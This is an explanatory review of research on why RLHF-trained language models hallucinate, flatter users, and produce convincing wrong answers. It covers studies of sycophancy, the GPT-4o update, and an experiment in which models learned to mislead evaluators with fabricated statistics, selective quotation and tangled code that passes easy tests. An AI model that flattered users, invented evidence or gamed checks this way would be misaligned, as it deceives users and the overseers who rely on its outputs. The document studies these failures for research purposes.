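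The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on held-out questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. At that point the unknown facts had done almost no harm, but with longer training they lowered accuracy. A model trained only on unknown facts answered 37.5% of test questions correctly at its peak and 25.8% after 50 passes. It also began making up answers to questions that the pretrained model had reliably answered correctly, and its accuracy on those fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

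Gekhman and colleagues summarised the pattern with a linear formula:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the numbers of known and unknown facts the model has learned, each divided by the size of the training set. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy. Learning unknown facts also lowered accuracy on kinds of question that were not in the fine-tuning data, though the coefficient was −3.0 instead of −8.3. This suggests the model had developed a general tendency to answer even when it lacked the relevant facts.

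As a remedy, the researchers also tried replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" in a training set where half of the facts were unknown. At its peak, the resulting model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It therefore got about 36% of all questions right and 22% wrong, compared with 43% right and 57% wrong for the model trained on the original answers. The remedy removed more than half of the errors, but the model would score seven points lower on a test that counts only right answers.

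Every answer in the original training data was true, so no rater's mistake can explain these results. They are the best evidence that demonstrations can cause hallucination even when raters miss no errors. It is less clear how much hallucination demonstrations cause in ordinary assistants, because the study used one model and short questions, and the harm appeared only after long training. However, developers don't always stop early. Ouyang and colleagues made 16 passes through InstructGPT's demonstrations because raters preferred the result, even though the usual measure of overfitting started to worsen after the first pass. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta has since applied this finding to Llama 3 by matching its fine-tuning examples to what the model had learned in pretraining.

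### Before and after human feedback

Ouyang and colleagues measured how often InstructGPT and GPT-3 made up content in tasks where they were supposed to use only the text in the prompt, such as summarization. InstructGPT did so in 21% of its outputs and GPT-3 in 41%, so the full training process roughly halved the rate on these tasks. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 without raters, so raters can't have caused it to make things up.

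After fine-tuning only on demonstrations, the model invented content less often than the finished InstructGPT did after RLHF. So the demonstrations brought the improvement, and the comparisons undid part of it. The rater account predicts an increase during RLHF, but these raters had the source text and could have found the inventions by reading it. They may have read too quickly, or liked fuller answers enough to overlook an unsupported detail. The reward model may also have failed to learn an objection that the raters did have. The result is a weak test of the demonstration account, since a model doesn't need to remember facts when the prompt contains them.

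The kinds of error that later training removes give the rater account better support. Kalai and colleagues note that later training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, which models copy from their training text. Many raters can recognise a conspiracy theory without looking anything up, but almost none could spot a wrong birthday. We would expect this pattern if RLHF removes the errors that raters can see. However, misconceptions also differ from birthdays in that the correct view often appears many times in the training text, so the model can give that view once training discourages the error.

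Calibration also changes in training. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives a 70% probability are right. In the GPT-4 technical report (2023), OpenAI tested this on multiple-choice questions. The average gap between the model's probabilities and its success rate, known as the expected calibration error, was 0.007 after pretraining and 0.074 after the later stages of training.

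Reinforcement learning can make a model overconfident even when the reward is perfectly accurate, so GPT-4's overconfidence may not have come from its raters. Suppose that on many similar questions, a model can only tell that option A is right 60% of the time and option B 40%. An automatic checker gives 1 point for a right answer, so A earns 0.2 points more than B on average. With β at 0.1 in the training objective described earlier, the best solution multiplies the odds of A by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. This raises the probability the model gives A from 60% to about 92%, although A is still right only 60% of the time.

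The model may also keep its information about uncertainty after the training. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), found that a simple rescaling of an RLHF model's probabilities restored most of its calibration. Worse calibration also doesn't necessarily mean more hallucination. By Kalai and colleagues' theorem, a model that never hallucinated would have to be badly calibrated in their sense. GPT-4's results are therefore weak evidence about whether raters were to blame.

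### Raters with sources

If raters reward false claims because they can't check them, giving them sources should help. Two early projects did this. In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 to search the web, collect quotations and write an answer that cites them. Raters compared answers using these quotations, so they didn't have to do their own research. The best version wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Raters preferred its answers 56% of the time over those written by the people who had provided the training demonstrations. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, 75% of its answers were true.

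The quotations helped the model as well as the raters, since a model that has found the right page has less need to guess. In 68% of comparisons, raters preferred the best version to one that used the same browser but learned only from demonstrations. This suggests that the raters' choices did add something beyond search, though the figure measures approval rather than accuracy.

DeepMind's GopherCite, described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), also had to give a quotation with each answer. Raters judged whether the answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. They found both to be true for 80% of answers to a selection of questions from Google searches, and for 67% of answers to harder questions from Reddit. When the system declined to answer the third of questions on which its reward model gave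 the lowest scores, these figures rose to 90% and 80%. Training on the raters' choices had therefore made the reward model somewhat able to predict which answers were likely to be bad.

A supporting quotation does not make a claim true. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite replied "wings" and quoted the advertising slogan. Nakano and colleagues worried that a model could choose sources that raters find convincing and leave out better ones that disagree. *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* predicts that optimising for human judgement will go a long way towards making models truthful, but points to signs in WebGPT that the approach is starting to break down. A quotation lets a rater check whether the answer matches it, but the rater still can't easily check whether the source is reliable or fairly chosen.

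Both systems support the rater account to a degree, because better-informed raters gave useful training data. To measure how much the raters' ignorance mattered, researchers would need to train two copies of a model with the same search tool and show the quotations to the raters for only one copy. Neither project reported such a comparison.

### Training without human raters

Another way to test the rater account is to train a model without raters. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model write several answers to the same request, such as one for a short biography. Software split each answer into separate claims and checked them against Wikipedia. They then trained the model to prefer the answers with more correct claims. Its share of false claims was 58% lower in biographies and 40% lower in medical answers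 than that of Meta's own chat version of the model, which had been trained with RLHF.

This suggests, in line with the rater account, that a better evaluator would have prevented many of the chat model's errors. But the researchers also reduced errors with a method that used no outside source. It scored each claim by how consistently the model gave the same answer when asked about it repeatedly. The model already had some information about which of its claims were doubtful, but its earlier training had not made it use that information.

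Training on automatically checked answers does not always reduce invented facts. In late 2024, developers began training reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, with large amounts of reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics and code. Software can check the answers to these problems, so human judgement plays a smaller part. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini (2025) reports that the older o1 hallucinated on 16% of the questions in PersonQA, a test about public figures, while o3 did so on 33% and o4-mini on 48%. OpenAI observed that o3 makes more claims overall, so it makes more correct claims as well as more incorrect ones.

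When a checker gives 1 point for a correct solution and 0 for anything else, as in the "no penalty" column in the table above, a model that is stuck on a mathematics problem loses nothing by guessing. The scoring account predicts that the model will learn to guess, and the habit may carry over to questions about people. OpenAI has not published enough about the training of o3 to test this, and these models also learned from people at some stages. But models invent facts before raters have seen any of their outputs, and still do so after training in which raters had a smaller role, so raters' inability to check facts can't be the whole cause.

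Kalai and colleagues also tested four later reasoning models on SimpleQA, then added a simple safeguard in which the model answered each question twice, compared its answers, and abstained if they disagreed. The error rates below are the published scores without a penalty minus those with a penalty of 1, so they may be off by a point.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
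|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard removed about two-thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Claude Opus 4.5, without giving any model new facts. It also reduced accuracy in every case, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

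Changing the instructions had a smaller effect. When the researchers stated in the question how the test would score errors and abstentions, all four models abstained more often as the penalty for errors rose. GPT-5's score with a penalty of 1 rose from 0.05 to 0.18. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. If they guessed only because they expected no penalty, telling them about the penalty should have stopped them. They seem to guess out of a habit that the instructions only partly change, or they are poor at judging how likely they are to be right.

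How often models invent facts also depends on the type of question. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports a test that asked 57 models to classify 200 bacteria with made-up names and allowed them to answer "NA" for species they didn't recognise. The models classified the made-up species about a third of the time, with rates from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for a small Llama model. GPT-5 identified 97.5% of the names as unknown and Grok 4 identified 96%, although both got nearly half of the SimpleQA questions wrong. Being allowed to answer "NA" probably helped. Models may also be better at detecting names that were absent from their training data than dates they learned imperfectly.

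### Hallucination rates in late 2026

The most recent broad comparison is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026), which tests models on specialist facts in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. The rate is 100% for a model that always guesses when it doesn't know the answer, and 0% for one that always admits it doesn't know. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%.

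A model can have a low hallucination rate without answering many questions correctly. In an earlier edition of Artificial Analysis's ranking, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. The benchmark therefore also reports accuracy and a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score of 46. It must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, which gives a hallucination rate of roughly 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, at 54. Together with its hallucination rate, this implies that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and only 5% wrongly.

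Developers can evidently build models that know a great deal and usually admit what they don't know, but these scores don't show whether raters, automatic checks or something else taught Gemini 4 Carbon to do so. Claude Fable 5.1 leads it by about nine points on accuracy alone. With a 3-point penalty for each error, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 45 and Claude Fable 5.1 about 2.

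## Sycophancy

Sycophancy is when a model agrees with or flatters a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. It is often easier for raters to see than an invented birthday, which they usually have no way of knowing is wrong. Suppose a parent writes that sugar makes children hyperactive and asks what the model thinks. One answer agrees, and the other explains that this is a common misconception. A rater who picks the first answer because she believes the claim too has made a verification failure. A rater who knows the claim is false but picks the same answer because it seems kinder to a tired parent has shown preference bias.

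One claim is that RLHF fails where raters cannot tell good outputs from bad. A vote for a sycophantic output fits that claim only if the rater could not tell that the output was worse. Models may also learn to agree with users before any rater compares their outputs.

### Five early assistants

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants trained on human feedback: Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2's chat version. In one test, they asked for comments on arguments, poems and solutions to mathematics problems. The assistants praised a text more when the user claimed to like it or to have written it, and less when the user claimed to dislike it. One argument explained that the sun looks white from space because sunlight contains all the visible colours. Claude 2 called the reasoning valid when the user claimed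 to really like the argument, but said the argument rested on a flawed premise when the user claimed to really dislike it.

In a second test, the user responded to a factual answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" GPT-4 changed its answer on 32% of questions and Claude 1.3 on 86%, and changes from right to wrong were more common than the reverse. Claude 1.3 said it had made a mistake on 98% of questions, including many it had answered correctly. Accuracy also fell by up to 27% when a user suggested a wrong answer, even when the user said they were really not sure. When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error, although they named the right poet when asked directly.

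In many of these cases the assistant had the right answer and gave it up, so ignorance can't explain them. The tests do not show where the habit came from, so Sharma and colleagues turned to the training data.

### What raters chose

Researchers took 15,000 comparisons from a public dataset of human judgements about helpfulness, which Anthropic had collected to train its models. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's stated beliefs. The researchers then fitted a statistical model that uses a weighted sum of these features to predict the chance that the rater chose the first answer. It predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly, about the same as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

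Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of raters' choices, though not always the strongest. Raters were also more likely to choose truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. This effect is small in a single comparison, but optimisation can enlarge it, as in the earlier example of the confident false answer.

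This looks like preference bias, because the statistical model separates the effect of agreement from that of truthfulness. But the estimate describes a choice between two equally truthful answers, where picking the more agreeable one may do no harm. The preference for agreement leads raters to choose false answers only if it also outweighs their preference for truth when the two conflict. GPT-4 labeled the answers for truthfulness, and raters may have missed errors that it detected.

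To study such conflicts, the researchers collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. The easiest included the claim that sound can travel through a vacuum, and the hardest the claim that all rocks are solid. For each misconception they prepared a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right", a correction with an explanation, and a sycophantic answer that argued for the false belief. To make the sycophantic answer as persuasive as they could, they generated 4,096 candidates and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

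The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer higher than a correction without an explanation for 95% of the misconceptions. The sycophantic answer was a full paragraph and the correction was one short sentence, so this result may reflect detail as much as agreement. When the correction included an explanation, the reward model usually scored it higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

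The researchers also showed crowd-workers the explained corrections and the sycophantic answers, with five people judging each pair. People tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder, as evaluator advantage predicts. These raters were not the users who held the false beliefs, so they had little reason to want agreement for its own sake. They also could not check facts, online or otherwise. Their errors are therefore better evidence of failed verification than of a preference for agreement.

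The reward model's errors had a partly different cause. When the researchers put a request for truthful answers before the conversation and had the same reward model score the answers again, it consistently selected less sycophantic ones. The reward model could therefore distinguish the answers better than its ordinary scores suggested, and had learned to weigh something other than truth. This resembles preference bias, though the reward model had learned from AI judgements of harmlessness as well as human judgements of helpfulness.

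### When optimisation increases agreement

A reward model that sometimes prefers agreement does not always make the trained model more sycophantic. Two kinds of sycophancy decreased when Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers, but some kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when sycophancy should increase and when it should decrease.

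They start from the exact best solution to the training objective. Let s be the strength of optimisation, which is 1/β in the notation used earlier. The solution gives each output y the probability p₀(y) × exp(s × r(y)) / Z, where Z is the average of exp(s × r(y)) over the starting model's outputs. Let g(y) be any bounded measure of a behaviour, such as how strongly an output endorses a false belief in the prompt. Their Theorem 1 is

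average of g after training − average of g before = Cov(g, exp(s × r)) / Z

The covariance is taken over the starting model's outputs, so training increases a behaviour exactly when the behaviour and the exponentiated reward are positively correlated across those outputs. The proof starts from the average of g after training, which equals the starting average of g × exp(s × r), divided by Z. Subtracting the starting average of g leaves the covariance divided by Z.

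If each output either agrees with the false belief or does not, the result becomes

change in the rate of agreement = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the share of the starting model's outputs that agree, m₁ is the average of exp(s × r) among those outputs, and m₀ is the same average among the others. Agreement increases if m₁ is greater than m₀. If the starting model almost never agrees, p × (1 − p) is close to zero, and training increases agreement only slightly unless the reward gap is very large.

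Only the average rewards of the two groups matter under weak optimisation, but as optimisation gets stronger, the exponential gives more weight to the few outputs with the highest rewards. In an invented example, the starting model agrees 30% of the time, and agreeing outputs have a reward of 0. Nine in ten of its corrections are curt and have a reward of −0.2, and the tenth is well explained and has a reward of 3. An agreeing output has a higher reward than most corrections, yet training at strength 1 reduces agreement to about 13.5%, because the model learns to write the well-explained correction more often. So it matters whether the starting model ever produces the explained corrections that Sharma and colleagues' reward model usually preferred.

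Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward gap to the raters. In pairs where one output agrees with the user and the other corrects them, the agreeing outputs have the higher average reward if and only if the log-odds of raters choosing them are positive on average. This holds if raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Collecting prompts from both sides of a dispute doesn't cancel raters' bias towards agreement, because raters who favour whatever the user believes will prefer opposite answers for users on opposite sides, and the reward model learns that agreement is good in general.

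To see how common such gaps are, the researchers added false beliefs to factual questions. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The researchers then had a model trained on demonstrations write several answers to each prompt, and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and decreased on the others, which is what the theory predicts.

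These reward models favoured the truth on most prompts, but the version of the model trained with full RLHF was more sycophantic overall than the version trained on demonstrations. The overall rate can rise if agreement increases more on a minority of prompts than it falls on the rest. The measured gaps may also differ from those in training, because the researchers instructed a model to agree or to correct, and a model without such instructions might write different answers.

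### The two mechanisms in numbers

The theorem takes the reward as given, so it applies equally to verification failure and preference bias. An invented example shows how they differ. Suppose a share q of raters spots the user's false belief. Those who spot it still prefer the agreeing answer with probability 0.2, and those who miss it prefer that answer with probability 0.7. Agreement then wins a share of comparisons equal to

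0.2 × q + 0.7 × (1 − q)

If 90% of raters spot the false belief, the agreeing answer wins 25% of comparisons. The Bradley-Terry formula converts this into a reward gap of ln(0.25/0.75), or −1.10, so the correction scores higher. If only 30% spot it, the agreeing answer wins 55% of comparisons and its reward is higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. For simplicity, the example assumes that all agreeing answers have the same reward, and so do all corrections.

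Suppose the starting model agrees 30% of the time, which is odds of 3 to 7. In the second case, training at strength 1 multiplies these odds by 55/45, and agreement rises to about 34%. At strength 5, the multiplier is (55/45)⁵, or about 2.7, and agreement rises to 54%. In the first case, training at strength 1 divides the odds by 3, and agreement falls to 12.5%. Training switches from raising agreement to lowering it, making the model more honest, once more than 40% of raters spot the false belief. A developer can raise the share above 40% by hiring better-informed raters or giving the existing ones time to look things up.

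The last two rows of the table show the result if raters who spot the false belief prefer agreement with probability 0.6 instead of 0.2, because they dislike seeing a user corrected.

| Those who spot it prefer agreement | Share who spot it | Agreement wins | Reward gap | Agreement at strength 1 | Agreement at strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time | 90% | 25% | −1.10 | 12.5% | 0.2% |
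| 20% of the time | 30% | 55% | 0.20 | 34% | 54% |
| 60% of the time | 90% | 61% | 0.45 | 40% | 80% |
| 60% of the time | 30% | 67% | 0.71 | 47% | 94% |

In this case, better checking makes little difference. Even if every rater spotted the false belief, raters would prefer agreement in 60% of comparisons, and training would raise the rate of agreement from 30% to 39% at strength 1 and to 76% at strength 5. Developers would have to change what raters reward, for example through the instructions they give them.

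Which rows are closer to real training depends on how often raters choose agreement even when they know the belief is false. Sharma and colleagues found that raters miss false beliefs, but did not tell their crowd-workers which beliefs were false. Shapira and colleagues worked with reward models, and found that rewards are sometimes higher for agreeing with false beliefs. Neither study measured how often raters knowingly choose such agreement, which would separate the two mechanisms.

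### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of sycophancy in a widely used product arose partly from user feedback. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company had noticed a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

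The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that user feedback can favour agreeable replies, and that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the effect worse. In a shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

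Before release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the model generally looked good, and users who tried it in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, and some were concerned about the change in tone. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. The company weighed the testers' concerns against the favourable results and released the model, a decision it later called wrong. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good.

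Preference bias explains much of this. People did not need special knowledge to notice the flattery, since testers had sensed a problem before release and OpenAI recognised it within days. The users in the trial could presumably recognise the tone as well as the testers could, and they liked it. People's ability to judge outputs explains the quick repair better than it explains the training. The case therefore counts against the claim that RLHF fails mostly where people cannot tell good outputs from bad.

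Verification failure probably played a part too, because users were judging replies to their own messages. A person who asks about a bad business plan usually thinks it is good, while a paid rater with some business experience might have seen the flaw at once. In the invented example, almost nobody who holds a false belief would notice the error, so q would be close to zero. Agreement would then win 70% of comparisons, and training at strength 1 would raise the rate of agreement from 30% to 50%.

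Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on the judgements of people who also wrote the prompts produces more sycophancy than training on independent judgements. They did not test this, and the GPT-4o case can't settle it, because OpenAI changed several things at once, called its account an early assessment and published no comparison with a model trained without the new signal. OpenAI also did not say what its primary signal consisted of, so we do not know how much paid raters limited sycophancy.

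A paid rater compares two answers and can notice that one is franker, whereas a user who clicks thumbs-up on a flattering reply usually has no frank reply to compare it with. The user also cannot judge the effects of a reply that encourages an impulsive decision, because those come later. A single warm reply may be reasonable, and the fault appears only when the same model praises almost everything.

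Users can also rate a model highly even though it has bad effects on them. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which sycophantic models misled novice problem-solvers, made people more overconfident and their attitudes more extreme, and encouraged dependence. A developer that trains on user satisfaction would miss these effects unless it measured them separately.

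### Sycophancy before raters compare outputs

Yang and colleagues dispute the usual view that preference training is the main source of sycophancy. They tested SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, open models with 3, 7 and 8 billion parameters whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. One test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer to a mathematics or medical question when the user objected. Another measured how often it sided with the user's stated opinion on politics, philosophy or language research, where 50% would be neutral. The third measured social sycophancy in responses to requests for personal advice, averaging how often the model offered emotional validation, avoided direct guidance and accepted the user's framing.

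| Test | Model | After pretraining | After demonstrations | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
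| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Social sycophancy increased most during training on demonstrations. The largest later increase was in OLMo 3, whose sycophancy on opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% during a final stage of reinforcement learning. That stage used automatically checked rewards, so raters' preference for agreement should have had no direct influence.

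The researchers also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They identified a pattern of activity inside each model that distinguished agreeing from disagreeing answers, checked that strengthening or weakening it changed the model's behaviour, and measured how strongly each dataset activated it. In all three models, the four highest-scoring datasets were demonstrations, and the models saw 7 to 43 times as many demonstrations as preference examples. In the preference data, the chosen answers scored higher on average than the rejected ones. This is consistent with Sharma and colleagues' finding that people's choices favour agreement, even if those choices had only a small effect on these models.

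The results weaken the claim that raters' preferences cause sycophancy, but do not refute it. Language models that had already gone through preference training wrote many of the demonstrations, so the demonstrations may reflect raters' preferences. The three models also learned directly from preference pairs, without the separate reward model used in standard RLHF. All three are small, and their rates of sycophancy may not apply to the largest commercial assistants.

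Other researchers find that different kinds of sycophancy have different origins. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. They measured how strongly each model favored its own answer over a wrong one, and how much of that preference disappeared when someone suggested the wrong answer. Every pretrained model gave some weight to a suggestion in the prompt, and more if it came from a professor than from an unreliable source. This is sensible to learn from human writing, since professors are more often right about their subjects.

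Giving way to an objection had a different origin. When the user only expressed doubt about an answer, pretrained models mostly kept it, while every model with later training abandoned correct answers more often than its pretrained version did. When the objection named another option, most models with later training gave up answers they held firmly almost as readily as answers they were unsure of. Yao and colleagues interpret this as compliance, because a model that was weighing evidence should keep its firm answers more often than its unsure ones.

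This conflicts with the first rows of the table, where pretrained models abandoned correct answers more often than finished models. The methods may explain the difference. Yang and colleagues used objections that escalated to justifications and citations, and had another model judge the replies. Yao and colleagues objected without giving a reason, and read the answer from the model's own probabilities. A pretrained model may be easy to persuade with a fake citation but not tend to apologise when someone sounds displeased.

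### Reducing it

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an output agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is ln(m₁/m₀)/s, or zero if m₁ is not greater than m₀. In the invented case where agreement wins 55% of comparisons, the penalty is 0.20, which cancels the reward gap and leaves agreement at 30%. They did not test the method, but report that Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy with a similar penalty in 2024.

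The penalty requires software that can detect agreement and a way of knowing which beliefs are false. The second requirement raises the problem of checkability again, because a developer could list known misconceptions but would have more trouble judging a user's account of a quarrel or plan for a new business. The penalty also only prevents agreement from increasing. If a model already agrees too much after learning from demonstrations, as Yang and colleagues found, the developer has to change the demonstrations or apply a larger penalty.

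Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy, and that developers should ask raters what is wrong with an answer instead of which answer is better. The paper reports no new experiments. Asking for errors might well help with a rater who knows that sugar does not make children hyperactive and favoured agreement only out of kindness, but a rater who believes the claim would find nothing to report. The claim that preference data cannot remove sycophancy is also too strong, since the reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested favoured the correction on most prompts. Cheng cites Sharma and colleagues as evidence that Claude, trained partly on written principles, is less sycophantic than models trained mainly on preferences, but in that study Claude 1.3 changed its answer most often when users questioned it, and GPT-4 least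 often.

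## Convincing wrong answers

A wrong answer is harder to catch when the model argues well for it, because the argument may make an evaluator more confident that the answer is right. A model that invents a birthday usually gives no such argument. RLHF could make wrong answers harder to catch by rewarding a model for arguing better, even if its answers are wrong as often as before.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported a much-cited experiment in which this seemed to happen. Three other researchers later tried to build on it and found serious faults in how the models were trained. The resulting dispute is largely about what the judge could see, so it matters for evaluator advantage.

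### The experiment

The first task was to answer questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens from the QuALITY dataset. For each question the researchers kept two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. Three to five people with no time limit had settled which answer was right. The second task was to write Python programs for problems from the APPS dataset. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the dataset's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

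The researchers used two small models with 7 billion parameters each, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming. They fine-tuned both on demonstrations, then trained them by reinforcement learning. For the reading task they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about reading passages and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models.

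For programming, the researchers did not have enough human verdicts to train a reward model, so they watched how people check programs. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the correlation of 0.63 between different evaluators' verdicts.

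They then hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the reading answers, and 10 students with Python experience to judge the programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests. They did not know whether the model had produced an output before or after RLHF. Evaluators earned $3 for a correct verdict on a reading answer and $1.50 for a wrong one, so they had a reason to judge accurately instead of rewarding what they liked. Their mistakes are therefore mostly verification failures, unlike many votes for sycophantic answers.

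In all three set-ups, correctness barely changed, but approval (the share of outputs that evaluators judged correct) rose. The table also gives the error rate (the share of verdicts that were wrong) and the false positive rate (the share of wrong outputs that evaluators judged correct).

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Error rate, before and after RLHF | False positive rate, before and after RLHF |
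|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a change in the questions cannot explain the increase. In the first row, evaluators did only slightly better than chance before RLHF and worse than chance after it.

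These figures also indicate where the extra approval went. If correctness stays the same, accepting more right outputs raises approval and lowers the error rate by the same amount, while accepting more wrong outputs raises both. The increase in accepted wrong outputs, as a share of all outputs, is therefore

(change in approval + change in error rate) / 2

For the programs, this is (14.3 + 14.4) / 2, or about 14.4 points, which accounts for the whole increase in approval. For the model trained on Chatbot Arena preferences, it is 8.4 of the 9.4 points. For the other reading model, it is 10.8 points. That is more than the total increase of 6.0, so evaluators must also have accepted fewer of its right answers.

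Carelessness does not seem to explain the errors. On the reading task, evaluators used the full three minutes for answers produced both before and after RLHF. They spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds) than on those written before it (540 seconds). Error rates rose for most evaluators in each of the three set-ups (71%, 76% and 90%), so a few gullible people did not produce the result.

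As a control, the researchers trained models on true correctness, using the answer key for reading and the full set of tests for programming. This time correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less. The reading model's explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often marked themselves as unsure. Evaluators of the programs became more confident, and their confidence better matched whether the programs were correct. The control used only 160 of the 250 questions, but it suggests that the convincing errors came from the flawed rewards rather than reinforcement learning itself.

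### How the outputs convinced people

In the reading task, models invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but evaluators found the evidence invented after RLHF more convincing. One question asked about the effect of redirecting funds to open-access journals, which are free to read. Both versions of the model wrongly answered that publishers would have more money. The version before RLHF argued in general terms. The version after RLHF gave quotations with figures showing that open access would add billions to the British and American economies, and an evaluator wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct. Wen and colleagues class these figures as fabricated. Even if they were true, they would be weak evidence about publishers' income.

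The model also picked out parts of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. One story was about the Belphins, who govern the Earth. The right answer was that they are robots, but the model said they were an alien race both before and after RLHF. An evaluator objected that the quotation given before RLHF did not support this, but accepted the quotations selected after it. Selective quotation is harder to catch than invented evidence, because an evaluator who looks up the quotation will find it. The arguments also became more consistent. Before RLHF, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other.

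After RLHF, the programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled loops and conditions. In one case, the program from before RLHF passed 58.1% of the dataset's tests, and its structure was clear enough for an evaluator to notice that it missed a condition. The program from after RLHF passed only 32.6%, but the evaluator could not follow it and resorted to writing three tests. The program passed all three, though they had not been used in training. Training on the two easiest tests had apparently taught the model to pass the kind of test people tend to write.

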